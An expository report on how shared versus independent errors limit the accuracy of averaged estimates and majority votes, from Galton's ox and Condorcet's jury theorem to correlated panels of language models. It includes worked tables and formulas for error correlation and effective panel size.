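# Independent and Shared Errors in Groups of Judges, Human and Artificial

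## Judges, errors and independence

A group of people or machines can often answer a question more accurately than its members can individually. The size of the gain depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If their errors differ in direction or fall on different questions, combining the answers cancels much of the error. If everyone makes the same mistake, the combined answer contains it too, and adding members hardly helps. Psychologists study this as the wisdom of crowds, political philosophers through jury theorems, and machine-learning researchers in the design of ensembles. The same problem now arises when people put one question to several language models and merge the replies.

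In this report, a judge is any person or system that gives an estimate, a probability or a verdict on a question with a correct answer. A panel is a set of judges whose answers are combined into one by averaging, taking the median or majority vote. In machine learning, a panel is called an ensemble.

### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, in the west of England. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it what a particular fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards and discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, which left 787. The middle guess, or median, was 1207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1198 lb, as Galton reported in *Vox Populi* (1907), so the crowd missed by 9 lb, or 0.8 per cent. But half the entrants missed by more than 35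 lb, since a quarter guessed below 1162 lb and another quarter above 1236 lb.

Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the entrants would reject any other figure as too high or too low. A reader of the journal asked about the ordinary average, and Galton (1907) gave it as 1197 lb in a letter three weeks after the article. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found small errors in the published figures. The correct median was 1208 lb and the ox weighed 1197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high and the average was correct.

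The average matched the true weight exactly, but a single ox is not enough to tell whether it would beat the median again. The low guesses strayed further from the median of 1208 lb than the high ones did, which pulled the average down to the true weight of 1197 lb. Wallis points out that discarding the most extreme guesses at both ends, a common precaution, moves the average back towards the median and makes it less accurate. There is stronger evidence that combining guesses helps, since a typical entrant was tens of pounds out, while the average and the median were each out by 11 lb or less.

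### Bias and noise

A judge's error consists of bias, which recurs in the same direction, and noise, which varies from one judgment to the next. If a farmer's guesses average 30 lb too heavy across many oxen, his bias is 30 lb, and the noise in each guess is the difference between its error and 30 lb. Separating bias from noise in one farmer takes guesses about many oxen. When many farmers guess the weight of one ox, their errors can be split similarly into the average error, which the crowd has in common, and the spread of the guesses around their average. In Plymouth the average error was zero. Galton's biographer Karl Pearson later calculated the spread as a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 62 lb.

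If a thick winter coat had made the animal look 50 lb heavier to everybody, the guesses would have varied just as much, and nobody reading the cards would have noticed anything odd. But the average would have been 1247 lb, and ten thousand more entrants would not have corrected it. Averaging removes noise, at a rate given by an exact formula, but does not reduce shared bias. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out, so if one judge always guesses 30 lb too high and another always guesses 30 lb too low, their average is accurate.

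A crowd's accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether its members tend to err in the same direction, and the Plymouth result may make crowds seem more accurate than they usually are. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested several statistical explanations of the effect against data. It found that assuming unbiased guesses predicts an enormous advantage for the crowd over its members, which the data do not show.

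### Independence, given the truth

Noise cancels fully only when the judges' errors are independent, meaning that, given the truth, learning that one judge is mistaken doesn't change the probability that another is. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, likewise state the condition as probabilistic independence of the judgments once the true state of affairs is held fixed.

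The phrase "given the truth" matters because competent doctors agree for a good reason. Two of them who examine the same hundred patients will reach the same diagnosis for most, since both diagnoses depend on whether the patient is ill. Testing for dependent errors therefore means looking only at the patients who have the illness. If the second doctor misses it more often among those the first doctor missed than among those the first doctor diagnosed correctly, their errors are dependent, however good the two doctors are.

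Keeping judges apart does not guarantee that their errors are independent, because they may all rely on the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are statistically independent because no voter influenced another. Galton was pleased that no oratory had swayed his entrants, but they were all looking at the same animal, so its appearance could have misled many of them in the same way.

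Error correlation puts a number on the dependence, from -1 to 1. For right-or-wrong verdicts, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the usual formula. Count the questions that both judges get right (a), those that only the first gets right (b), those that only the second gets right (c) and those that both get wrong (d). Then

correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

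Two judges who fail on exactly the same questions have an error correlation of 1. Independent judges score about 0, apart from chance. A negative score means that each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. For numerical estimates, the correlation uses the sizes of the errors instead. The calculation subtracts each judge's average error first, so a constant bias shared by both judges does not affect the correlation. For example, two judges can have uncorrelated errors even if both overestimate weights by an average of 50 lb.

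### Three judges and ten questions

A small example shows how much the overlap of errors matters. Judges A, B and C answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the panel goes with the majority. Each judge gets seven right, which leaves nine errors in total. In the table below, only the distribution of these errors across the questions varies. Each group of letters shows which judges get one question wrong, and all three are right on every question not listed.

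| Where the errors fall | Majority right on | Average error correlation of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C, C | 10 | −0.43 |
| ABC, ABC, ABC | 7 | 1 |
| AB, AB, AC, BC, C | 6 | 0.21 |
| ABC, AB, A, B, C, C | 8 | 0.21 |

In the first row, no two judges err on the same question, so two correct judges outvote each mistaken one and the panel makes no errors. In the second row, the judges are identical, so the panel does exactly as well as any one of them. In the third row, the panel does worse than each of its members. Eight of the nine errors fall in pairs, and each pair produces a wrong majority, so the panel gets four questions wrong. Paired errors cause more wrong verdicts than the same number of errors shared by all three judges, because two wrong votes are enough for a majority and a third changes nothing.

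I should add nothing to the accuracy of the judges to get from 6 to 10; 

In theory, a panel's designer only has to make the judges err on different questions, but this is hard to do. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider negatively correlated errors very unlikely in real problems. There is little room for separate errors even in the example, where those in the first row already fall on nine of the ten questions. A fourth judge with three errors would have to share at least two of them with another judge.

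Independent errors are the more usual benchmark. If three independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, according to Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that such majorities become more accurate as judges are added. Kuncheva and colleagues also enumerated the ways three judges' errors can fall on ten questions. If each judge is right on seven, the majority can be right on six to ten. If each is right on six, there are 28 possible arrangements. The majority does better than with independent errors in 12 of them, the same as a single judge in 11, and worse than a single judge in 5. These counts are not probabilities, because nobody knows how often each arrangement occurs in practice.

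In the last two rows of the table, every pair of judges has the same correlation, yet the majority is right on six questions in one row and eight in the other. A pairwise correlation does not show whether A and B share errors on the same questions as A and C. Kuncheva and colleagues list a more extreme case among judges who are each right on six of ten questions, where panels with identical pairwise figures have majorities that are right on four, six and eight. Lower correlation is generally better, but the average over pairs does not determine the panel's accuracy.

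### Better than whom?

People who say that a crowd "beats the experts" may be making any of three comparisons, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The easiest to pass sets the panel against its average member. Dietrich and List have this one in mind when they remark that the average individual error in Plymouth was far greater than the median's. For a median, part of the success is automatic. If the true value lies above the median, then every guess below the median is further off, and that is already half the crowd, as *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) observes. A crowd of fools would pass that test. (Majority votes come with no such guarantee, as the panel that scored six shows.)

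The best member in hindsight, here the winner of the contest, is harder for a group's estimate to beat. By interpolation in Galton's table, about one entrant in nine came closer to the true weight than the median did. The average equaled the true weight of 1197 lb, but one entrant had also guessed 1197 lb, so the average could only tie. A winner in hindsight need not be an expert, however. If the guesses had followed a bell curve centered on the true weight, with Pearson's spread, about five of the 787 would have matched it to the pound by luck.

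Anyone deciding whether to ask a crowd or hire a butcher needs to compare the crowd with an expert chosen beforehand, which cannot be done with the data from Galton's contest. F. H. Perry-Coste, writing to the journal from Cornwall, suspected that most entrants in such contests were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, so the result would reflect expert rather than popular judgment. He mentioned a butcher's son under thirteen who already judged weights better than the father who had trained him. Galton replied that the number of entrants and the wild guesses at either end suggested plenty of amateurs, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. He proposed that future cards include a line for the entrant's occupation. Without that information, there is no way to identify the butchers and see how well one chosen before the contest would have done.

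The three comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same panel. If three judges answer nine, six and six of ten questions correctly, and their majority answers eight correctly, the panel beats its average member, who scores seven, but loses to its best. Asking the best judge alone would have been wiser only if someone had reason beforehand to expect that judge to score nine.

### Correct answers and diverse judges

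All of this assumes that the question has an answer that is correct whatever the panel decides, such as the weight of the ox, whether a patient has an infection, or whether a forecast comes true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such questions "correctness-apt" and mentions judgments of taste as likely exceptions. It also notes that political questions are often vague. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the correct answer may differ between the two. Galton largely ignored this distinction when he compared his entrants to voters and recommended the median to juries setting damages and councils voting grants of money. The median may be a fair way to settle a grant, but one can't call it accurate without first saying what the true amount was.

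The word "diversity" also needs care, because it covers several things. A panel benefits from diversity of errors. Diversity of backgrounds may produce it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats differences in information and reasoning as what makes judgments less correlated. But people from different backgrounds only tend to make different errors. A farmer, a vet and an accountant who all read the same faulty scale will make the same mistake. Three doctors with the same training may well make different mistakes if each runs a separate test on the patient.

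Disagreement among judges is no safer a guide. Guesses of 1250, 1300 and 1350 lb for Galton's ox differ widely, but all are too high. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten statistical measures of diversity and found no generally accepted definition of it. In an example they give with verdicts, two judges are always right and a third is always wrong. The majority is therefore always right, and one of the ten measures, based on how evenly the votes split, gives the panel its highest possible score. If a copy of the bad judge replaces one of the good ones, the majority is always wrong, but the diversity score stays at its maximum.

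## Averaging estimates: how much error cancels

When judges give numerical estimates and the panel averages them, an exact equation relates the panel's accuracy to how much its members disagree, whereas disagreement between verdicts has no agreed measure. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes averaging numerical estimates as the one limited case in which researchers agree on how to quantify diversity.

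The equation works with squared errors, so a miss of 10 counts as 100 and a miss of 20 as 400. Call the spread of a panel the average squared distance between the judges' estimates and the panel's own average. Then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the judges − spread.

The proof takes a few lines. Write x for a judge's estimate, c for the panel's average and t for the truth. The judge's error splits into two parts, x − t = (x − c) + (c − t), and squaring gives

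(x − t)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)².

If we average each term over all the judges, the middle term becomes zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The judges' average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the squared error of the average, and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the equation. The proof holds for any list of numbers, including random ones, so the judges need not be independent or competent.

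Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this result for panels of neural networks and called the spread "ambiguity". Many readers know it as the diversity prediction theorem, the social scientist Scott Page's name for it. His lecture slides apply it to Galton's ox, where the entrants' average squared error was 2,956.0, the spread was 2,955.4 and the crowd's squared error was the difference, 0.6. That spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 54 lb, less than Pearson's 62 lb. On Wallis's corrected figures, the crowd's error would be zero. In every version, spread made up almost all of the entrants' average squared error, which is why so much of it cancelled.

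### Three numbers

Suppose the truth is 100 and three judges estimate 90, 102 and 120. The first row of the table shows the result for these estimates, and one estimate is different in each of the other two rows.

| Estimates | Average | Judges' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 102, 120 | 104 | 168 | 152 | 16 |
| 78, 102, 120 | 100 | 296 | 296 | 0 |
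| 90, 102, 150 | 114 | 868 | 672 | 196 |

In the first row the average misses by 4, so its squared error is 16, far below the judges' mean squared error of 168. It could not have exceeded 168, because a spread is never negative, and it would have equaled 168 only if all the estimates were identical. This is the easiest comparison a panel can face, and when estimates are averaged and errors are squared, the panel never loses it. The equation does allow the average to do worse than the best judge, as it did here, where the second judge missed by 2.

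A larger spread doesn't always make the average more accurate, though people often read the minus sign in front of the spread as advice to make panels as diverse as possible. In each of the last two rows, one judge has become less accurate and the spread has grown. In one row the new error offsets the others and the average is exactly right, while in the other it adds to them and the average misses by 14 instead of 4. Moving an estimate changes both terms on the right of the equation, so the growth in the spread alone doesn't determine whether the average improves. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) states the claim correctly: of two sets of estimates with the same average distance from the truth, the more diverse set has the more accurate mean.

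### Disagreement has a price

Krogh and Vedelsby were quite aware of that condition. "We want the networks to disagree!" they wrote, but they had just specified that the networks' own errors must not rise. They then tried to produce disagreement by training five small networks on 200 examples of a simple curve and hiding a different portion of the examples from each. A network that sees fewer examples learns less well, so the hope was that the extra disagreement would more than pay for the loss. When Krogh and Vedelsby hid 40 examples from each network, the panel's error was the same as when they hid none. In other set-ups the result went either way. (They also left out runs in which fewer than four of the five networks had learned the task, and keeping those runs would have made the hiding look better.)

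Wood and colleagues give a general formula for the trade-off. A panel's expected error equals its members' average bias, plus their average variance, minus their diversity. This error is averaged over the training data a model might have received and excludes randomness in the answers themselves. For squared error, bias is the square of a member's systematic error, and variance is the noise from learning from one sample of data rather than another. More diversity reduces the panel's error only if bias and variance stay fixed.

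When Wood and colleagues added more decision trees of the same depth to a panel predicting Californian house prices, the average bias and variance stayed the same, and the whole improvement came from diversity. When they kept ten trees and changed their depth, all three changed. They also compared panels of small and larger neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using an error measure suited to probabilities. The small networks disagreed considerably more, but the larger ones were so much more accurate individually that their panel had the lower error. I think this is what usually happens when someone recruits weak judges for variety. The judges do disagree more, but that may not make up for their lower individual accuracy.

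The equation applies only to squared errors and plain averages, but Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They derive similar equations for some other error measures, each with its own way of combining the estimates. They also prove that for right-or-wrong verdicts, the benefit of disagreement necessarily depends on which answer is correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in a 2007 blog post, *The Error of Crowds*. Averaging reduces the mean squared error because squaring is convex: the penalty grows faster as the miss gets larger. Suppose two judges estimate 100 and 116 when the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 0 and 256, which average 128, while their average estimate of 108 has a squared error of only 64. If the penalty were instead the square root of the miss, the judges' penalties would be 0 and 4, which average 2,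 while the average estimate's penalty would be about 2.8. Picking a judge at random would then be better than averaging. This can happen when only a near-exact answer is worth anything, as with a prize for the closest guess. For most estimates, a large miss is at least proportionately worse than a small one, so averaging does no worse than a random pick.

The squared error of the average can't be negative, so the equation implies that the judges' average squared error is at least as large as their spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that the typical judge is far from the truth, even when nobody knows what the truth is. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose what a panel of five networks should learn next, by repeatedly taking the example on which the networks disagreed most out of 800 random ones. The panel learned faster than with random examples. They also note that close agreement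 doesn't imply a small error, because the judges may all be wrong in the same way.

### What correlation does to an average

The equation describes a single question after the judges have answered. Predicting how a panel will do on many future questions requires an assumption about how the judges' errors vary together. In the simplest case, n judges have no bias, their noise has the same standard deviation s, and the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation r.

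The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s² each, counting every pair in both orders. Averaging divides the sum by n and so divides its variance by n². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which equals r·s² + (1 − r)s² / n.

The second form is easier to read. If r is positive, one can think of each judge's error as the sum of a common part, shared by all the judges on a given question, and a private part. The private part has variance (1 − r)s², and its contribution to the error of the average shrinks towards zero as n grows. The common part has variance r·s², and the variance of the average cannot fall below this however many judges are added.

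A panel of correlated judges can thus be described by the smaller number of independent ones who would do equally well. Independent judges numbering m would have an expected squared error of s²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above gives the effective number of judges,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this equivalence for sources of information in general. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so a panel of any size is worth at most ten independent judges when the error correlation is 0.1, and at most two when it is 0.5. Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, write that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

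When judges' errors are negatively correlated, the effective number of judges exceeds the actual number, but in a large panel the average correlation can be only slightly negative. Variance can't fall below zero, so for n equally noisy judges the average correlation r can't fall below −1/(n − 1). This limit is −1 for two judges, whose errors can be perfectly opposed, and −0.125 for nine.

### Nine novices and an expert

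Suppose a novice's typical error is 10 and an expert's is 6, where typical error is the square root of the average squared error over many questions. Suppose also that none of the judges is biased. The table shows how the novices perform at different error correlations.

| Error correlation | Typical error of nine novices | Effective number of judges | Typical error of an unlimited crowd | Novices needed to beat the expert |
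|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 0.35 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 6.3 | no number is enough |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 8.9 | no number is enough |

Nine independent novices easily beat the expert. At a correlation of 0.3, nine narrowly lose, and it would take twelve to win. The number needed climbs steeply as the correlation rises further, because the floor approaches the expert's squared error of 36. With s² at 100, the floor reaches 36 when r is 0.36, and from there on no number of novices can beat the expert. At a correlation of 0.8, nine novices are hardly better than one.

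The table also suggests that a panel's organiser can gain more by lowering the correlation between judges than by adding judges. For nine novices with a correlation of 0.3, lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces the typical error from 6.1 to 5.4, while adding more novices at the same correlation reduces it to 5.5 at best. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reports that Hogarth reached a similar conclusion in 1978, finding that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation is worth more than one chosen simply for being the most accurate available.

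Correlations between real judges are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of pages, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu infer that in many cases consulting many experts is not worthwhile.

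I would be careful with that inference, because these are correlations between the experts' judgments, and the formula for the effective number uses correlations between their errors. If each manager's forecasts correlated at about 0.77 with actual sales, and the managers' errors were independent, their forecasts would still correlate at 0.6 with one another (0.77 squared). So a correlation of 0.6 could occur with a large shared error or with none, and we can only find out which by comparing the judgments with the actual outcomes. The overlap in training and information that Broomell and Budescu describe makes some shared error likely, but we can't calculate its size from these correlations.

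### Bias stays where it is

The table assumes that the judges have no bias. If they do, the expected squared error of their average increases by the square of their average bias. If the nine independent novices each guess 5 too high on average, with the same noise as before, the expected squared error of their average rises from 11.1 to 36.1. Their typical error is then just over 6, slightly worse than the expert's. With a bias of 7, no number of novices could beat the expert. The error correlation is still zero in both cases, because it ignores constant biases.

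Wood and colleagues work out when the biases of learned models offset one another. Averaging models from the same family, such as neural networks of one design that differ only in their training samples, removes noise but leaves the panel with the same bias as its members. If the models come from families with different systematic errors, the panel's bias is smaller than the members' average bias.

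A constant bias is easy to correct once someone notices it. A record of past questions would show that the novices guess 5 too high, and subtracting 5 from their average would remove the bias. This correction doesn't work for the common part of correlated noise, because it raises estimates on some questions and lowers them on others.

### Two unequal judges

So far every judge on the panel has been equally accurate. When one of two judges is more accurate, the choice is often between asking that judge alone and averaging both. In 1969, Bates and Granger studied combining two forecasts. Their example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, compares two statistical models' predictions of airline passenger miles in 1953 with the plain average of those predictions.

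Let the better judge have a typical error of s and the worse one k times as much, with no bias in either. The expected squared error of their plain average is

(s² + k²s² + 2rks²) / 4.

This is smaller than the better judge's s² when 1 + k² + 2rk is less than 4. Solving that for k gives the condition

k < −r + √(r² + 3).

When two judges' errors are independent, averaging their estimates is more accurate than using the better judge alone as long as the worse judge's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. This limit falls to 1.30 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.05 at 0.9, so at 0.9 averaging does worse than the better judge alone even if the other judge's typical error is only 6 per cent larger. If the two judges are equally accurate, averaging helps at any correlation below 1, though the gain may be tiny.

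A single novice's typical error is 10 and the expert's is 6. The ratio, 1.67, is just under the limit at which averaging stops helping when errors are independent. Averaging their two estimates reduces the typical error from the expert's 6 to 5.8, and a correlation of 0.07 between their errors is enough to eliminate that gain.

A plain average is a crude way to combine two such people, of course, and the obvious improvement is to give the novice less weight. Suppose the novice gets a weight of w and the expert 1 − w. Starting from w = 0, a little weight on the worse judge reduces the expected squared error if r is below 1/k, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. Above that ratio it increases the error, and the best weight is negative. The full formula, which Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, take from Bates and Granger, gives the best weight on the worse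 judge as

w = (1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk).

For the expert and the novice the threshold is 0.6.

| Error correlation | Typical error of the plain average | Best weight on the novice | Typical error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | −0.30 | 5.7 |

The threshold is easier to understand if the novice copies the expert's estimate and adds unrelated mistakes of his own. If those mistakes have a typical size of 8, his total error comes to 10 and its correlation with the expert's error is exactly 0.6. He knows nothing that the expert doesn't, so it is best to ignore his estimate.

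When the correlation is above 0.6, the novice exaggerates the expert's errors. If the expert is too high, the novice tends to be higher still. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and they estimate 106 and 110. With a weight of −0.30 on the novice, the combined estimate is 1.3 × 106 − 0.3 × 110 = 104.8, which is below both estimates. An average with positive weights would have to fall between them. Radchenko and colleagues explain the benefit in the same way: highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side, and a negative weight lets the combination move outside the range between them, towards the truth. This is why the last column of the table improves again at 0.8.

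The gain depends on knowing the correlation and the two error sizes precisely, which is rarely possible. Take two judges with typical errors of 10 and 10.5. If their errors correlate at 0.95, the best weight on the worse judge is 0.02, but at 0.98 it is −0.65. A modest record of past answers could hardly distinguish the two correlations. Radchenko and colleagues show that the weights are most unstable in cases like this, where the judges are almost equally accurate and their errors almost identical. According to *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, this instability helps to explain why weighted averages meant to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice.

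## Majority votes: what independence gives and correlation takes away

Many questions call for a verdict instead of a number. A panel can't average "guilty" and "not guilty", but it can count votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how accurate the majority should be. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), Laplace gave the first formal proof of Condorcet's jury theorem in 1812, but it was then long forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. Political philosophers now use it to argue that democracies tend to make good decisions.

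### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every judge has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. The number of judges, n, is odd, so ties cannot occur. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches 1.

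The probability that exactly k of the n judges are right is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The bracket counts the ways of picking which k judges are right, and the rest is the probability of any one of those ways. The majority is right when k is more than half of n, so its accuracy is the sum of this expression over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. For nine judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, k runs from 5 to 9 and the sum is

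0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.980.

A majority vote of nine such judges is therefore right 98 per cent of the time and beats an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. Seven judges would also beat the expert, at 96.7 per cent, but five would not, at 94.2 per cent.

The theorem works because each vote is like the toss of a coin that comes up correct 80 per cent of the time. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near 80 per cent as the number of votes grows, and a majority needs only a little more than half.

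This explains the limit, but not why each step towards it helps. Suppose two judges join the panel. They can change the verdict only if the existing panel was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Sometimes they rescue a wrong verdict and sometimes they spoil a right one. The net change in the majority's accuracy is

C × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1),

where C is the number of ways of picking (n + 1)/2 judges out of n. With p above one half this is always positive, though it soon becomes small. For 80 per cent judges, going from one to three adds 9.6 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds 1.4.

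With weaker judges, the majority's accuracy rises more slowly as the group grows. If nine independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 73 per cent of the time. But a large enough group can be right almost every time even if its members are barely better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, the probability that their majority is correct is about 0.99999999987. They count this against the theorem's premises, since no real electorate is close to infallible.

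### When most judges are wrong

When p is below one half, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 70 per cent of a quiz audience believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, one person picked at random is right 30 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three people is right 22 per cent of the time, and among nine only 10 per cent.

Few people are worse than chance across a whole field. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that anyone who noticed such a record could reverse their judgments. Reversing them doesn't help with an occasional trick question, because the people it fools don't know it is one. Even when judges are right on most questions, there can be a few on which the majority is almost certainly wrong.

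Judges also differ in ability, which Condorcet's version doesn't allow for. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that, for independent judges of differing ability, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the panel grows if the judges' average accuracy is above one half, and to 0 if it is below. Small panels can depart from this rule. In one of their examples, three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and two are always wrong. Their average accuracy is 48 per cent, but the majority is right whenever all three good judges are, which is 51.2 per cent of the time.

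When judges differ in ability, a larger panel is also not guaranteed to do better. If two independent 80 per cent judges join the 95 per cent expert and all three votes count equally, the majority is right 94.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone. With four such judges instead of two, the figure rises to 96.5 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse case, in which each new member is less competent than the last and the majority's accuracy falls towards one half.

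### A shared part and a private part

Real judges often rely on the same evidence and training, so their errors tend to coincide. The simplest model of this for verdicts resembles the division of noise into common and private parts in the averaging of estimates. Each judge has a hidden score on each question,

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

and answers correctly if the score is no higher than a fixed cutoff. W is the same for every judge on a given question, and one can think of it as how misleading the question is. ε is private, with a separate value for each judge. Both follow the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

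The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the latent correlation. The square roots keep the variance of the score at ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1 and make the correlation between any two judges' scores exactly ρ. Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which finds z from a share. For judges with accuracy p, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(p). When p = 0.8, the cutoff is 0.84, because 80 per cent of the bell curve lies below 0.84.

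*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies this model to panels of language models. The model comes from credit risk analysis, where it is called the Vasicek model. There the shared part could be the state of the economy, which makes many borrowers default together.

To find the error of an unlimited panel, hold W fixed at its value for one question. Only the private parts now vary, so the judges' errors on that question are independent and Condorcet's reasoning applies. The crowd is certain to be right if each judge is more likely right than wrong, and certain to be wrong in the opposite case. Private parts are positive as often as negative, so the balance tips exactly where √ρ × W reaches the cutoff. The crowd is therefore wrong on every question for which W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, and the share of such questions is

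error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

In this formula, Φ⁻¹(p) is the margin that the judges' skill gives them on a typical question. Dividing it by √ρ, the typical size of the shared part, shows how unusual a question must be to wipe out that margin. The minus sign and the outer Φ turn the result into the share of questions at least that unusual. For judges who are right 80 per cent of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.3, 0.84/0.55 = 1.54, and 6.2 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.54 standard deviations above its average. The private weight √(1 − ρ) does not appear because private errors cancel completely in an unlimited crowd.

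The table gives the results for judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time. The second column shows the ordinary correlation between their right-or-wrong verdicts.

| Latent correlation | Correlation of the verdicts | Error of nine judges | Error of an unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 15.1% | 13.9% |

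At a latent correlation of 0.1, nine judges still narrowly beat the expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited number of judges would only match the expert at a correlation of about 0.26, and would do worse at 0.3. At 0.6, nine judges achieve most of the improvement possible with any number, and they are wrong about three quarters as often as one judge.

Low correlations harm a large vote much less than a large average. At a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of an average can't fall below about a third of a single judge's. At the same latent correlation, a majority vote with an unlimited number of judges is wrong only a fiftieth as often as a single judge. A vote is right whenever most judges are right, so a shared error does no harm until it is large enough to push most of them to the wrong answer.

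The second column matters when comparing studies, because a latent correlation of 0.3 and a verdict correlation of 0.16 describe the same pair of judges, each 80 per cent accurate. Using the verdict correlation in the formula instead of the latent one would make the panel look more reliable than it is.

Li and Hai prove that when correlation is positive both on cases that deserve approval and on cases that don't, every rule that uses only the votes, not just majority rule, leaves some error, however large the panel. To test how well the model describes actual panels, they estimated the accuracy and correlations of 28 language models on half the items of four approve-or-reject benchmarks, then predicted the costs of the panels' mistakes on the other half. Predictions that assumed independence accounted for 84.0 per cent of the variation in those costs, compared with 90.6 per cent for predictions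 with a single shared factor and 96.7 per cent for predictions with a separate correlation for every pair. A single shared factor is thus a fair first approximation, but it misses some of the differences between pairs.

At the correlations found in practice, a majority vote can still have a high error rate however many judges are added. For openly available models from different families, Li and Hai put most of the latent correlations they could estimate between 0.24 and 0.85. If all judges were right 80 per cent of the time and equally correlated, the error rate of a majority vote with unlimited judges would be 21 per cent of a single judge's error rate at a correlation of 0.24, and 90 per cent of it at 0.85.

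### Opinion leaders and other patterns

In the one-factor model, any positive latent correlation leaves a floor under the majority's error rate, but this result depends on how the judges' errors are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical alternative that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, in which one judge is an opinion leader and each of the others copies the leader's verdict with some probability.

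Call that probability c, and suppose that each person's own judgment is right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which happens with probability (1 − c)p. If this is above one half, the majority of an unlimited crowd is always right, even when the leader is wrong. If it is below one half, the majority is right only when the leader is.

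For 80 per cent judges the switch comes at c = 0.375. At 0.37 the majority of an unlimited crowd is always right, while at 0.38 it is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as the leader alone. In small panels the change is more gradual. With c = 0.3, the majority of a leader and eight followers is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for nine independent judges, even though its accuracy would still approach 100 per cent as the panel grew.

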